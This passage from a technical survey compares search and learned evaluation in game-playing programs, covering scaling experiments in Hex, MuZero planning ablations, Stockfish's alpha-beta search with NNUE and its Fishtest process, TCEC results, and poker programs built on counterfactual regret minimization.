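Better networks and longer searches both improve play, so a programmer with limited computing power has to divide it between training and search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computing in one could replace computing in the other in Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues had used.

Jones chose Hex because he could shrink its board without changing the rules. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved copies during training, giving him 2,800 players. Each pair on the same board size played 1,024 games, half with each colour, and every player used a search of 64 nodes (positions in the tree). He anchored the ratings to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these small boards.

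Jones took the strongest player at each amount of training computation. Between random and perfect play, these players' ratings rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training computation. A player with twice as much training as its opponent won about two thirds of the games, slightly less than the roughly 70% implied by that slope. To check whether the ratings depended on long chains of opponents, Jones also played every agent against one top player. The results were noisier but followed the same pattern.

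He then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes on the 9 by 9 board. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player could reach the same rating with about 15 times less computation per move. This trade-off held until the search was down to one node, which involves no look-ahead.

Here is an example with invented budgets. Suppose that a network takes 500,000 arithmetic operations to evaluate a position, about the size that Jones found sufficient for perfect play on this board:

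| Training operations | Operations per move for the same rating | Network evaluations per move |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 150 million | 300 |
| 10^16 | 10 million | 20 |
| 10^17 | 0.67 million | 1.3 |

The second program takes an extra 9 × 10^15 operations to train but uses 140 million fewer on each move, so its total computation breaks even after about 64 million moves. Search requires much less computation overall for a program that will play only a few matches, while more training can be the better choice for one that will play millions of games.

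Jones expected search to require less compute, relative to training, than it did. His two findings together imply that doubling the search adds about 130 Elo, which is between Braun's figure for chess and the figure for Go. But small Hex boards unusually favour raw networks, because a modest network can learn to play perfectly on them. Every model was also trained with search, even those that later didn't need it to play.

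### Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) tested whether the relationship between training and strength is the same in other games. They trained AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five pieces. They rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players, and repeated each training run six times from different random starting points.

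They described the effect of training computation C with the formula

E = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

where E is the first player's expected score against the second, and the exponent α shows how strongly extra training improves play. They also estimated α from Jones's results:

| Game | α | Expected score with twice the training | Elo gain from ten times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 0.71 | about 520 |
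| Connect Four | 0.55 | 0.59 | 220 |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 0.59 | 220 |

A score of two thirds corresponds to an exponent of 1. Doubling the training therefore helps much less in Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex, and Jones's rule does not apply to board games in general. The number of legal moves does not seem to explain the difference, since Connect Four and Pentago have the same exponent even though Connect Four has at most 7 moves per turn and Pentago has up to 288. Neumann and Gros suggested that the type of game or the design of the networks might explain it. They kept the number of layers constant, while Jones varied it.

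Their experiments did not measure how much search extra training can replace, so they do not extend Jones's factor of 15 beyond small Hex boards. If extra training improves play less in another game, it may also replace less search there, depending on how much search improves play in that game.

### Search during training and search during play

Removing search after training does not undo its effect on what the network learned. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of search in MuZero: producing the targets that the policy learns from, choosing the moves that generate training data, and choosing moves in the final test.

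The experiments covered eight tasks: 9 by 9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three video games and three simulated control problems. Scores ran from 0% for a random network to 100% for the full program. Versions that computed their training targets without deep search still looked one step ahead to do so.

| Version | Deep search for training targets | Search for moves in training | Search for moves in the test | Median score |
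|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Better training targets mattered more in Go, Sokoban and Cheetah (making a simulated animal run). Better training data mattered more in the video games *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Hero* and Minipacman, and in the control tasks Humanoid and Acrobot (swinging a two-part pendulum upright). Search during the final test helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot.

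Training did not usually need deep search. Even in Go and Sokoban, training with a search limited to two steps ahead produced reasonably strong policies. Larger searches during testing did not help much either. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 simulations in the tasks other than Go, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than the standard program's.

Errors in MuZero's learned model are one possible reason. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) shows that the model becomes less accurate for moves that the program's own policy would rarely choose. In two simple tasks, Lunar Lander and *Breakout*, search without the policy's guidance failed completely when it used the learned model. But replacing the learned model with the exact simulator improved the median score in Hamrick's tests by only about 2 points, so model errors can be only part of the explanation. In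 many of these tasks, a well-trained policy already chooses good actions, so search has little to correct.

Search mattered in both training and play for Go, the only two-player board game in the study. The Go program was much weaker than AlphaGo Zero. It won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level.

### Networks trained to guide a search

All these ablations take a network that learned alongside a search and make it play alone, and a different network might do better in that role. A policy that guides a search can rank the best move second or third, as long as it gives the move enough probability for the search to find it, but a policy that plays alone has to rank that move first. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's policy, like AlphaGo Zero's, learns from the share of visits a search gives each move.

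Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks for five board games without any search. Their method, KLENT, has the network estimate a value Q(a) for each move directly, along with its policy p(a). It then computes an improved policy:

p′(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + β log p(a)) / (α + β)]

The program chooses its training moves from p′, and the network learns to reproduce p′. The constant β keeps the new policy close to the old one, while α keeps some randomness in the choice of moves. Ota and colleagues used α = 0.03 and β = 0.1. In the earlier three-move example, if a network had predicted the final values itself, this formula would raise move C's probability from 15% to about 96% with no search tree.

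When every program played without search, KLENT needed 75 million simulated game steps to reach an average win rate of 50% against a set of reference opponents. Gumbel AlphaZero, which uses the same efficient search as Gumbel MuZero but is given the rules, needed 300 million. KLENT's advantage was largest in Go, Hex and Othello, and the two methods were about equal in small versions of chess and shogi.

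This result supports the concern that an ablation can underestimate what a network could do alone. But KLENT's networks were also better at guiding a search. When all the programs used 800 simulations per move, KLENT won 77% of its games on average, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 32% for AlphaZero. Its advantage seems to come from learning more efficiently in general, rather than from being especially suited to play without search. Anthony and colleagues' finding in Hex is also evidence against a simple conflict between playing alone and guiding a search, since training on visit shares made their network stronger than training on only the move the search chose.

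The comparison used small networks and limited training, and most of the games had small boards. On a full-size Go board, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero. Ota and colleagues note that methods with search may still produce stronger players when training can use thousands of processors.

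## Stockfish's development record: a new evaluation, the same kind of search

The experiments with AlphaZero-style programs kept a network and took away its search. Stockfish's history allows the opposite comparison, because its developers replaced the evaluation and kept the alpha-beta search. Volunteers have developed Stockfish since 2008. They added a neural network for evaluating positions in 2020 and later deleted the hand-written evaluation. They test most changes in thousands of games, so the project has a long public record of what each part contributes.

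### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search keeps two limits to decide which parts of the minimax tree it can skip. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of getting at least, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to at most. When a branch falls outside these limits, the program stops examining it because one of the players would avoid it.

Suppose that a program looks three plies ahead. White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and White has two answers to each reply. This gives eight final positions, which the program examines in order:

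| White's move | Black's reply | Final positions and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 1: +3, 2: +5 |
| A | A2 | 3: +6, 4: skipped |
| B | B1 | 5: +2, 6: +4 |
| B | B2 | 7 and 8: skipped |

After A1, White would choose position 2, so A1 is worth +5 and beta becomes +5. After A2, White can get at least +6 by choosing position 3. Black will therefore prefer A1 whatever position 4 is worth, so the program skips position 4. Move A is worth +5, which becomes alpha. After B1, White can get only +4, so B is worth at most +4. Since A is better for White, the program skips the whole branch under B2.

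The program has examined five positions instead of eight, but the saving depends on the order of the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had no score from A to compare with and could not have skipped B2 so early. Samuel assumed an ideal order when he estimated the saving in checkers. Much of the work on alpha-beta programs has therefore gone into guessing the best move before searching.

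### How Stockfish narrows the search

With plain minimax, an engine that evaluates millions of positions per second would search only about eight to ten plies deep, according to Stockfish's FAQ. Stockfish searches much deeper because it adds several hand-written methods to alpha-beta.

Iterative deepening means searching to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, until time runs out. The shallow searches help the deeper ones because the best moves at one depth are usually good candidates at the next, and the program tries them first.

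The transposition table stores the results of earlier searches so that the program can reuse them when it reaches the same position by a different move order, which happens often. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that Stockfish 15.1 lost about 48 Elo when its table shrank from 64 MB to 1 MB in games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. With four times as much thinking time, it lost 95 Elo when the table shrank from 256 MB to 1 MB. These results support the complaint that Stockfish had too little memory in its 2017 match against AlphaZero, although the tests used far smaller tables and slower searches.

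Quiescence search applies Shannon's advice to evaluate only quiet positions. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the program continues with forcing moves until the exchanges are over. The anonymous *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development* says that Stockfish searches captures, promotions and some checks at this stage, and estimates that about a quarter of all evaluations happen here.

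Null-move pruning relies on making a move in chess being nearly always better than passing. The program lets one player pass and searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the player who passed still scores above beta, the most the opponent would allow, a real move would presumably do at least as well, so the program drops the branch. For example, if beta is +1 and White still has +3 after passing, Black would never have entered this position.

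The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes a player's position worse. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2002) introduced a version that detects most such positions and searches them again. On average, it also built a smaller tree than the standard version and found more tactics. In *Null move*, Pope posted the rule from one version of Stockfish. The rule includes a verification search and applies only when the player has at least one piece besides the king and pawns, since zugzwang is most common in endings without such pieces. In a code comment, the developers put its value at about 40 Elo.

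Late-move reductions depend on move order. The program searches the most promising moves first, to full depth, and searches later ones less deeply. If a later move does better than expected, the program searches it again more deeply. Extensions follow important moves, such as checks, beyond the normal depth.

Unlike the shortcut in alpha-beta, pruning and reductions can change the result of a search. Stockfish discards more than 90% of moves, and it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would find at a lower depth. Its developers accept these mistakes because the time saved elsewhere outweighs them.

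### A network that fits inside alpha-beta

Stockfish's network design came from shogi. In 2018 most of the strongest shogi programs evaluated a position by adding up learned weights for the relative positions of three pieces at a time. A program can update such a sum quickly after a move, but a sum can't easily represent an arrangement that helps in one situation and is useless in another. A neural network can, but the large networks of the time needed graphics processors and ran efficiently only when evaluating many positions at once.

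In *EUNN*, Nasu (2018) proposed a network that runs on an ordinary processor and evaluates one position at a time. This suits alpha-beta, which often needs one position's score before it can decide whether to examine the next. Nasu called the design NNUE, a reversed abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network".

Each input to the network is 0 or 1 and stands for the square of a player's own king combined with the type and location of one other piece. In chess, for example, an input could stand for "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". Nasu's shogi network has 125,388 inputs, or 1,548 for each of the 81 squares where the king can stand. Captured pieces stay in play in shogi, so there are always 38 pieces besides the two kings, and only 38 inputs are 1.

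Each input j has a column W(j) of 256 weights. The first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are on, together with a constant column b:

v = b + Σ W(j), summed over the inputs that are on

The program stores the resulting 256 numbers, which programmers call the accumulator. When a move leads from position p to position q, it doesn't need to repeat the sum:

v(q) = v(p) − Σ W(j) for inputs that turn off + Σ W(j) for inputs that turn on

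An ordinary move changes one piece's square, so it turns one input off and another on. A capture also turns off the captured piece's input. A king move changes all of that player's inputs, because each includes the king's square, so the program has to recompute that player's sum from scratch.

The program keeps one accumulator from each player's point of view. It joins them with the player to move first, which gives 512 numbers, and passes these through three small layers to get a single score. The arithmetic for the two accumulators shows why the design is fast:

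| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Multiply all inputs by all their weights | 2 × 125,388 × 256 = 64.2 million multiplications |
| Add only the columns of the 38 active inputs | 2 × 38 × 256 = 19,456 additions |
| Update after an ordinary move | 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions |

The later layers cannot use this shortcut, because almost all of their inputs may change after each move. They require 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications per position. Nasu kept them fast by storing their weights as 8-bit integers, which a processor can multiply in large groups with a single instruction. More than 99.9% of the network's 32 million weights are in the first layer, where the program uses only a few at a time. Nasu chose the layer sizes so that a program could examine about as many positions per second as it did with the older sum of weights.

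Stockfish's developers measured the effect of incremental updates in a development version from August 2023. Without them, Stockfish's speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions per second, and it lost about 68 Elo. The network's evaluations were identical either way, so the whole loss came from searching fewer positions.

### From the first network to Stockfish 19

Stockfish adopted NNUE, a neural-network evaluation, on 6 August 2020. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two matches between the network and the hand-written evaluation, both using the same alpha-beta search. The network version was 93 Elo stronger in 60,000 fast games on a single processor thread, and 89 Elo stronger in 40,000 somewhat longer games on eight threads.

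The network won even though it was slower. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, a news report from the time, put its speed at over 50 million positions per second, half the previous rate. The better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed, at least at these time limits.

Stockfish initially used both evaluations. On the day the network arrived, a contributor proposed using it only when material was fairly even and leaving lopsided positions to the faster hand-written formula. The change gained about 18 Elo in a short test, according to the patch notes in the forum thread *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817)*. The hand-written formula became less useful as the networks improved. By August 2023, when the developers deleted it, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the project documentation quoted in *SF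 wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it.

The next table lists the main releases. The dates come from Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating site, and the release record in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). The gains for Stockfish 12 and 14 come from fast games reported in *Useful data*. The other gains are the developers' own figures, most of which they give as "up to" a certain number of points.

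| Version | Date | Elo gain | Change in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | September 2020 | 174 over version 11 | NNUE on by default |
| 14 | July 2021 | 148 over version 12 | New network with 45,056 inputs per side |
| 15 | April 2022 | 36 over version 14 | – |
| 16 | June 2023 | 50 over version 15 | Sixth version of the network design |
| 16.1 | February 2024 | 27 over version 16 | Hand-written evaluation removed, small second network added |
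| 17 | September 2024 | 46 over version 16 | – |
| 17.1 | March 2025 | 20 over version 17 | – |
| 18 | January 2026 | 46 over version 17 | Inputs for threatened pieces |
| 19 | September 2026 | 44 over version 18 | Inputs for pairs of pawns, small network removed |

Stockfish 16.1 used its small second network to quickly evaluate positions that one side was clearly winning. The network therefore served much the same purpose as the 2020 compromise with the hand-written formula. Stockfish's developers removed the small network in version 19 because it had performed poorly in some of the positions assigned to it.

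The measured gains depend heavily on test conditions. The developers measured 36 Elo between versions 14 and 15, but *Useful data* reports 74 from fast games. From version 15 to version 18, the gains in the table add up to 142 Elo, while Computer Chess Index has a gain of 92 at its shortest time limit and 22 at the next one. Top engines draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, which shrinks the measured differences between them, so Stockfish's developers start many test games from positions where one side has a clear advantage.

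Comparing thinking time measures progress in a way that depends less on draws. At short time limits, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. The developers say it needed 16 times as long in longer games, but the published matches for those games only go up to eight times. At that point, Stockfish 17 was still ahead by 46 Elo in games from unbalanced openings.

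### Leela's networks as teachers

The first Stockfish networks learned to predict the scores that searches of moderate depth gave to millions of positions. Training a network to reproduce the output of a stronger or slower system is called distillation. Here the slower system was a search, so the network's quick estimate included some of what a search would have found.

For later networks, the developers used training data from Leela Chess Zero. Leela's project supplied billions of positions for Stockfish 14, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Leela's data was essential for training Stockfish 17's networks, according to that version's release notes. For Stockfish 18, the developers could train on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For Stockfish 19, they used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions.

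Leela's large network learned from games in which it guided a tree search, and Stockfish's small network then learned from Leela's evaluations. Search therefore contributes to Stockfish twice, first through the data that shaped its evaluation and again when it chooses each move. The small network may evaluate so well because a much larger network has already scored its training positions, so it doesn't have to learn good judgement from wins and losses alone.

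### How Fishtest accepts a change

Stockfish's developers decide which changes to keep using Fishtest, which plays test games on volunteers' computers. The modified version plays the current version from many starting positions. They play each position twice, swapping colours, so that neither benefits from a favourable start. Each pair of games gives the modified version 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points, and Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that counting these five outcomes requires far fewer games than counting each game separately as a win, draw or loss.

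Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which keeps comparing two hypotheses as results arrive. For a new idea in fast games, the hypotheses are a gain of 0 and a gain of 2 points:

LLR = log (probability of the results if the gain is 2 / probability of the results if the gain is 0)

The change passes if the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, a change that adds nothing has about a 5% chance of passing. The points are "normalized Elo", a version of the scale that corrects for how often the engines draw.

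Stockfish's *Creating my first test* sets out the usual procedure:

1. The change must pass in games with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move.
2. It must then pass in games with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses at this stage as gains of 0.5 and 2.5.
3. The project's maintainers review the code. They can still reject it, especially if it adds a lot of complexity for a small benefit.

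A useless change would pass both tests less than once in 400 attempts. The project tests more than 10,000 ideas a year, according to *Chessformer*, so a few useless changes probably still pass.

A developer can also propose to remove code. The hypotheses are then a loss of 1.75 and a gain of 0.25, so the tests only have to show that the simpler version probably isn't much worse. Developers could therefore use the same tests to remove any part of the search that stopped being useful.

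A search change from May 2026 shows how small the improvements have become. It penalised entries in the transposition table that did not fit the current search. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) records that the change passed its first test after 434,784 fast games, with 111,417 wins and 110,528 losses, a gain of 0.7 Elo. It then passed a test of 81,018 slower games, gaining about 1.7 Elo. Both estimates are probably a little high, since a sequential test tends to stop during a run of good results.

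The maintainers enforce the rules even after accepting a change. On the same day, they reverted another change because the submitted code differed from the code in one of its tests. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) notes that the accepted version had passed the long removal test but not the fast one, and that it should have gone through the stricter test for new ideas.

Fishtest can also adjust constants in the search. It plays a version with one constant slightly raised against a version with the same constant slightly lowered, then moves the constant a small step towards the winner's value. Programmers write Stockfish's search algorithm by hand but use game results to set some of its constants.

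### What happened to search after 2020

If a good enough evaluation made search less important, Stockfish's developers might have stopped working on it once they had the network. They did the opposite. One way to see this is the branching factor, the number b for which b^depth equals the number of positions examined. A lower value means a more selective search. These figures come from one search of the starting position by each version:

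| Version | Positions examined to depth 30 | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (2018) | 134.8 million | 1.87 |
| Last version before NNUE (July 2020) | 40.6 million | 1.79 |
| 12 (2020) | 41.4 million | 1.79 |
| 15 (2022) | 17.5 million | 1.74 |
| 17 (2024) | 6.3 million | 1.69 |

Replacing the evaluation barely changed the size of the search, but over the next four years the search shrank to less than a sixth of that size. The difference grows with depth. Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49. These numbers do not measure strength directly, because a program can reach a greater nominal depth by ignoring more moves, and two versions may examine quite different lines at the same depth. But Stockfish became much stronger over this period, so its developers found ways to prune that helped its play more than they hurt it.

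The search also began to correct the network. Stockfish 18 does this with a technique called "correction history". After searching a position, the program compares the result with the network's estimate and stores the difference under features such as the arrangement of pawns. It then adjusts its estimates of later positions that share those features. If the network has repeatedly rated positions with a certain pawn structure half a pawn too high, the program lowers its score for the next one. Samuel's checkers program learned from the same kind of difference but changed its evaluation permanently, whereas Stockfish's corrections last only for the current game. According to the release notes, this and other refinements made version 18 better at recognising stalemates and fortresses (positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely).

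Extra search still improves play, though by less than before. In very fast games, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth about 38 Elo for both Stockfish 7 and Stockfish 12, and about 25 for Stockfish 15. Some of the decline may come from strong engines drawing more often.

A program that uses endgame tables doesn't have to search or evaluate the positions they cover. The tables were worth about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11, 7 to Stockfish 12 and less than 3 to Stockfish 15. Better networks and search made them almost unnecessary, and better networks also made the hand-written evaluation unnecessary. The core of the search never became unnecessary, although the same tests for removing code applied to it.

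This is good evidence that search remained useful in Stockfish through successive changes, but much weaker evidence that any strong chess program must have search. Fishtest compares a version of Stockfish with a slightly different version, and both use a network designed for alpha-beta. Without search, such a program would be left with an evaluation meant for positions where captures and threats have already been resolved. Nobody has tested a Stockfish rebuilt around a large network trained to choose moves without search. Gradual changes might never lead to such a design, because the intermediate versions would be slower and weaker and would fail their tests.

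### A small network or a large one

Stockfish and Leela divide computation between evaluation and search very differently. Stockfish evaluates a position in less than a microsecond and can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful computers. One of Leela's recent networks has 191 million parameters and needs about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per evaluation. An ordinary evaluation by Nasu's network needs roughly 36,000, counting multiplications and additions separately, so Leela's needs about 200,000 times as many. Stockfish's networks have grown since the first version, so the ratio is now smaller.

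Leela's large network and Stockfish's small one, NNUE, suit different kinds of search. A large network runs efficiently on a graphics processor when the program submits many positions together, and Leela's Monte Carlo tree search can collect these from different parts of its tree. Stockfish's alpha-beta search constantly uses the result for one position to decide whether it needs to evaluate the next. NNUE is also so small that sending its work to a graphics processor would take longer than doing it on the main processor.

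The balance between speed and accuracy also matters within Stockfish. *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (Next Chess Move, 2026) records that a network the developers adopted in August 2026 ran slightly slower than the one before it, but that its better evaluation outweighed the lost speed in games with very long time limits. Lost speed matters less when the program has plenty of time, because the last few positions it examines add little.

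Leela has also benefited from better evaluation without a change to its search. When its developers replaced a convolutional network of 195 million parameters with the 191-million-parameter network, the full engine gained over 100 Elo at each of three time limits. This is close to what Stockfish gained from its first network in 2020, even though Leela already had a strong learned evaluation. In both engines, better evaluation added to search rather than replacing it.

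Rating lists put Stockfish ahead. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, quote ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela on one major list, CCRL, as of 19 April 2026. A gap of 208 points predicts that Stockfish would score about 77%, but their matches in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) have been closer. Each season ends with a 100-game final:

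| TCEC season | Stockfish's opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Leela | 52–48 |
| 25 | Leela | 52–48 |
| 26 | Leela | 57–43 |
| 27 | Leela | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 (September 2025) | Leela | 57.5–42.5 |
| 29 (April 2026) | Reckless | 59–41 |

The score in season 28 implies a gap of about 53 Elo, a quarter of the gap on the rating list. Differences in hardware could explain much of this discrepancy, because Leela depends on powerful graphics processors. The openings and the range of opponents also differ. According to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Leela lost one game in that final because it ran out of time in a drawn position, probably due to a bug.

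Stockfish won the TCEC season 29 final, its 19th title and 12th in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Its opponent, Reckless, also combines alpha-beta search with a small network. Leela missed the final but scored 50% against Stockfish in the division that decided the finalists, according to a post in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026). Blass gave that score little weight because Leela and Stockfish played so few games against each other in the division.

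Leela has won shorter TCEC events. With its new network, it beat Stockfish in the final of Cup 11, a 32-engine knockout, and won Swiss 6 and Swiss 7, which each had about 40 entrants. Opponents play far fewer games against each other in these events than in a 100-game final, so the better engine loses more often. In a Swiss tournament, results against weaker engines also count towards the standings, so an engine can finish first without being the strongest in direct matches.

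## Poker matches against professionals: Libratus and Pluribus

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so a program can search from the current position without considering how the players reached it. This doesn't work in poker, because each player holds private cards. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built two programs, Libratus and Pluribus, that search in a different way and beat top professionals. In small versions of poker, researchers can also calculate exactly how far a strategy falls short of perfect play, with and without search, which gives them a kind of evidence that chess and Go do not.

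Libratus and Pluribus play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table during the hand. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise by any amount up to all of their chips. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is a forced bet at the start. With a $100 big blind, a player who wins 50 mbb per hand averages $5 per hand.

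### Why hidden cards make search harder

The value of a bet in poker depends on what the player would have done with other hands. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold to those bets, and the hand will earn little. If the player sometimes makes the same bet with a weak hand, opponents have to call more often. A program therefore needs a probability for each action with every hand it might have, not just the one it holds.

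A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching to another strategy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, each player chooses the three options with equal probability. Poker between two players is a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent, as long as the players take turns in the favoured seat. Exploitability measures how far a strategy σ falls short of this:

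exploitability of σ = u(σ*) − u(σ, BR(σ))

Here u(σ*) is the player's expected result when both sides play an equilibrium, and BR(σ) is the best response, the strategy that wins the most against σ. A player who always chooses Rock in rock-paper-scissors with $1 stakes has an exploitability of $1, because the best response is to always choose Paper. In Imbue's podcast interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown said the aim in poker was a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it.

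Rock-Paper-Scissors also shows how ordinary search fails. Suppose player 1 chooses first, in secret, and searches one move ahead, assuming player 2 will play the equilibrium strategy. Rock, Paper and Scissors all have a value of 0, so the search may settle on Rock every time. Player 2 can then switch to Paper and win every game. Unlike the value of a chess position, the value of a secret choice depends on how often the player makes it.

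In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) used a game called Coin Toss to explain a further problem. It is a version of matching pennies in which one player can decline to play. Player 1 sees how a coin landed and can sell it or play it. Selling is worth +$0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. If player 1 plays the coin, player 2 guesses how it landed. A correct guess costs player 1 $1, and a wrong guess earns player 1 $1. The next table shows how well player 1 can do against different strategies for player 2:

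| How often player 2 guesses heads | Player 1's best choice with heads | Player 1's best choice with tails | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Sell, +$0.50 | Play, +$1.00 | +$0.75 |
| 50% | Sell, +$0.50 | Play, $0 | +$0.25 |
| 25% | Either, +$0.50 | Either, −$0.50 | $0 |
| 0% | Play, +$1.00 | Sell, −$0.50 | +$0.25 |

Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. If the two selling prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing itself would be unchanged. Player 2 therefore cannot work out how to guess by looking only at the part of the game that begins when player 1 plays the coin. In poker, such a part is a subgame, which includes everything that can follow a given sequence of bets and shared cards, whatever private cards the players hold.

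A simple way to solve a subgame is to assume that the opponent has followed a known strategy so far. Suppose player 2 believes that player 1 plays 75% of the coins that land heads and 50% of those that land tails. When player 1 plays a coin, the probability of heads is then 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 60%, so player 2's best response is always to guess heads. But player 1 can then switch to selling every coin that lands heads and playing every coin that lands tails, which earns $0.75 on average. Researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving because its result may be much easier to exploit than the strategy it replaces.

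### Counterfactual regret minimization

Both Libratus and Pluribus find their strategies with forms of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that learns from self-play. CFR keeps a number called a regret for each action in each situation, and repeats these steps:

1. The program plays a simulated hand against itself, using its current strategy. At first it acts at random.
2. At each of one player's decisions, it works out what every other available action would have earned. It can do this because it knows the strategies of all the players.
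3. It updates the regret of each action a by the rule R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v, where v(a) is the expected result of the action and v is the average result of the current strategy.
4. It sets the new probability of each action in proportion to its regret, and gives actions with negative regret a probability of zero. If no action has a positive regret, it chooses among them at random.

Here is an invented example of one decision over two rounds of learning, with results in big blinds:

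| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probabilities | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First results | −4 | +2 | +5 |
| Regrets | −5 | +1 | +4 |
| Second probabilities | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Second results | −4 | +2 | −1 |
| Regrets | −8.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| Third probabilities | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The average result in the first round is +1, so raising gains a regret of 4 and becomes the main choice. By the second round, the opponent has learned to deal with raises, so the program moves back towards calling. The strategy may keep swinging like this, but in a two-player zero-sum game its average over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

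Libratus and Pluribus learned their main strategies from self-play, as AlphaZero did, using Monte Carlo versions of CFR. These versions sample some of the possible events in each simulated hand, because exploring them all would take too long. Both programs store the results in large tables, and neither uses a neural network.

### How Libratus plays

A stored table giving a strategy for every decision point would make search unnecessary. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) reported that they had essentially solved a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. That game has about 10^13 decision points, and a form of CFR could cover all of them in advance. The two-player no-limit game has about 10^161, so no computer could calculate or store a full strategy for it.

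Libratus therefore starts from a simplified game, or abstraction, as Brown and Sandholm explained in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The abstraction includes only some bet sizes, since there is little difference between a bet of $100 and one of $101. It also groups similar hands into buckets and treats all the hands in a bucket as identical. The first two betting rounds have few enough combinations of private and shared cards to need no buckets. In the third round, the abstraction reduces 55 million distinct combinations to 2.5 million buckets, and in the fourth, it reduces 2.4 billion to 1.25 million.

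The solution to this simplified game is the blueprint, a complete but coarse strategy. The program computed it by playing trillions of hands against itself over several months, according to MIT Technology Review's *Noam Brown*. This computation ran on Bridges, a machine at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC). PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017) reports that Libratus also used Bridges during its match against professionals.

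In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually plays directly from the blueprint. From the third round on, it solves the rest of the hand as a new subgame, treating every combination of cards separately. In these later rounds, it uses the blueprint only to estimate how much each of the opponent's possible hands should earn.

These estimates allow safe subgame solving, which doesn't require the opponent to have followed any particular strategy. Libratus adds a choice at the start of the subgame, where an imaginary opponent can, with each possible hand, either enter or leave and take the amount that hand would earn against the blueprint. The program then solves this larger game with CFR. If the new strategy were worse than the blueprint against some hand, the opponent would profit by entering with it, so the solution has to defend against every hand.

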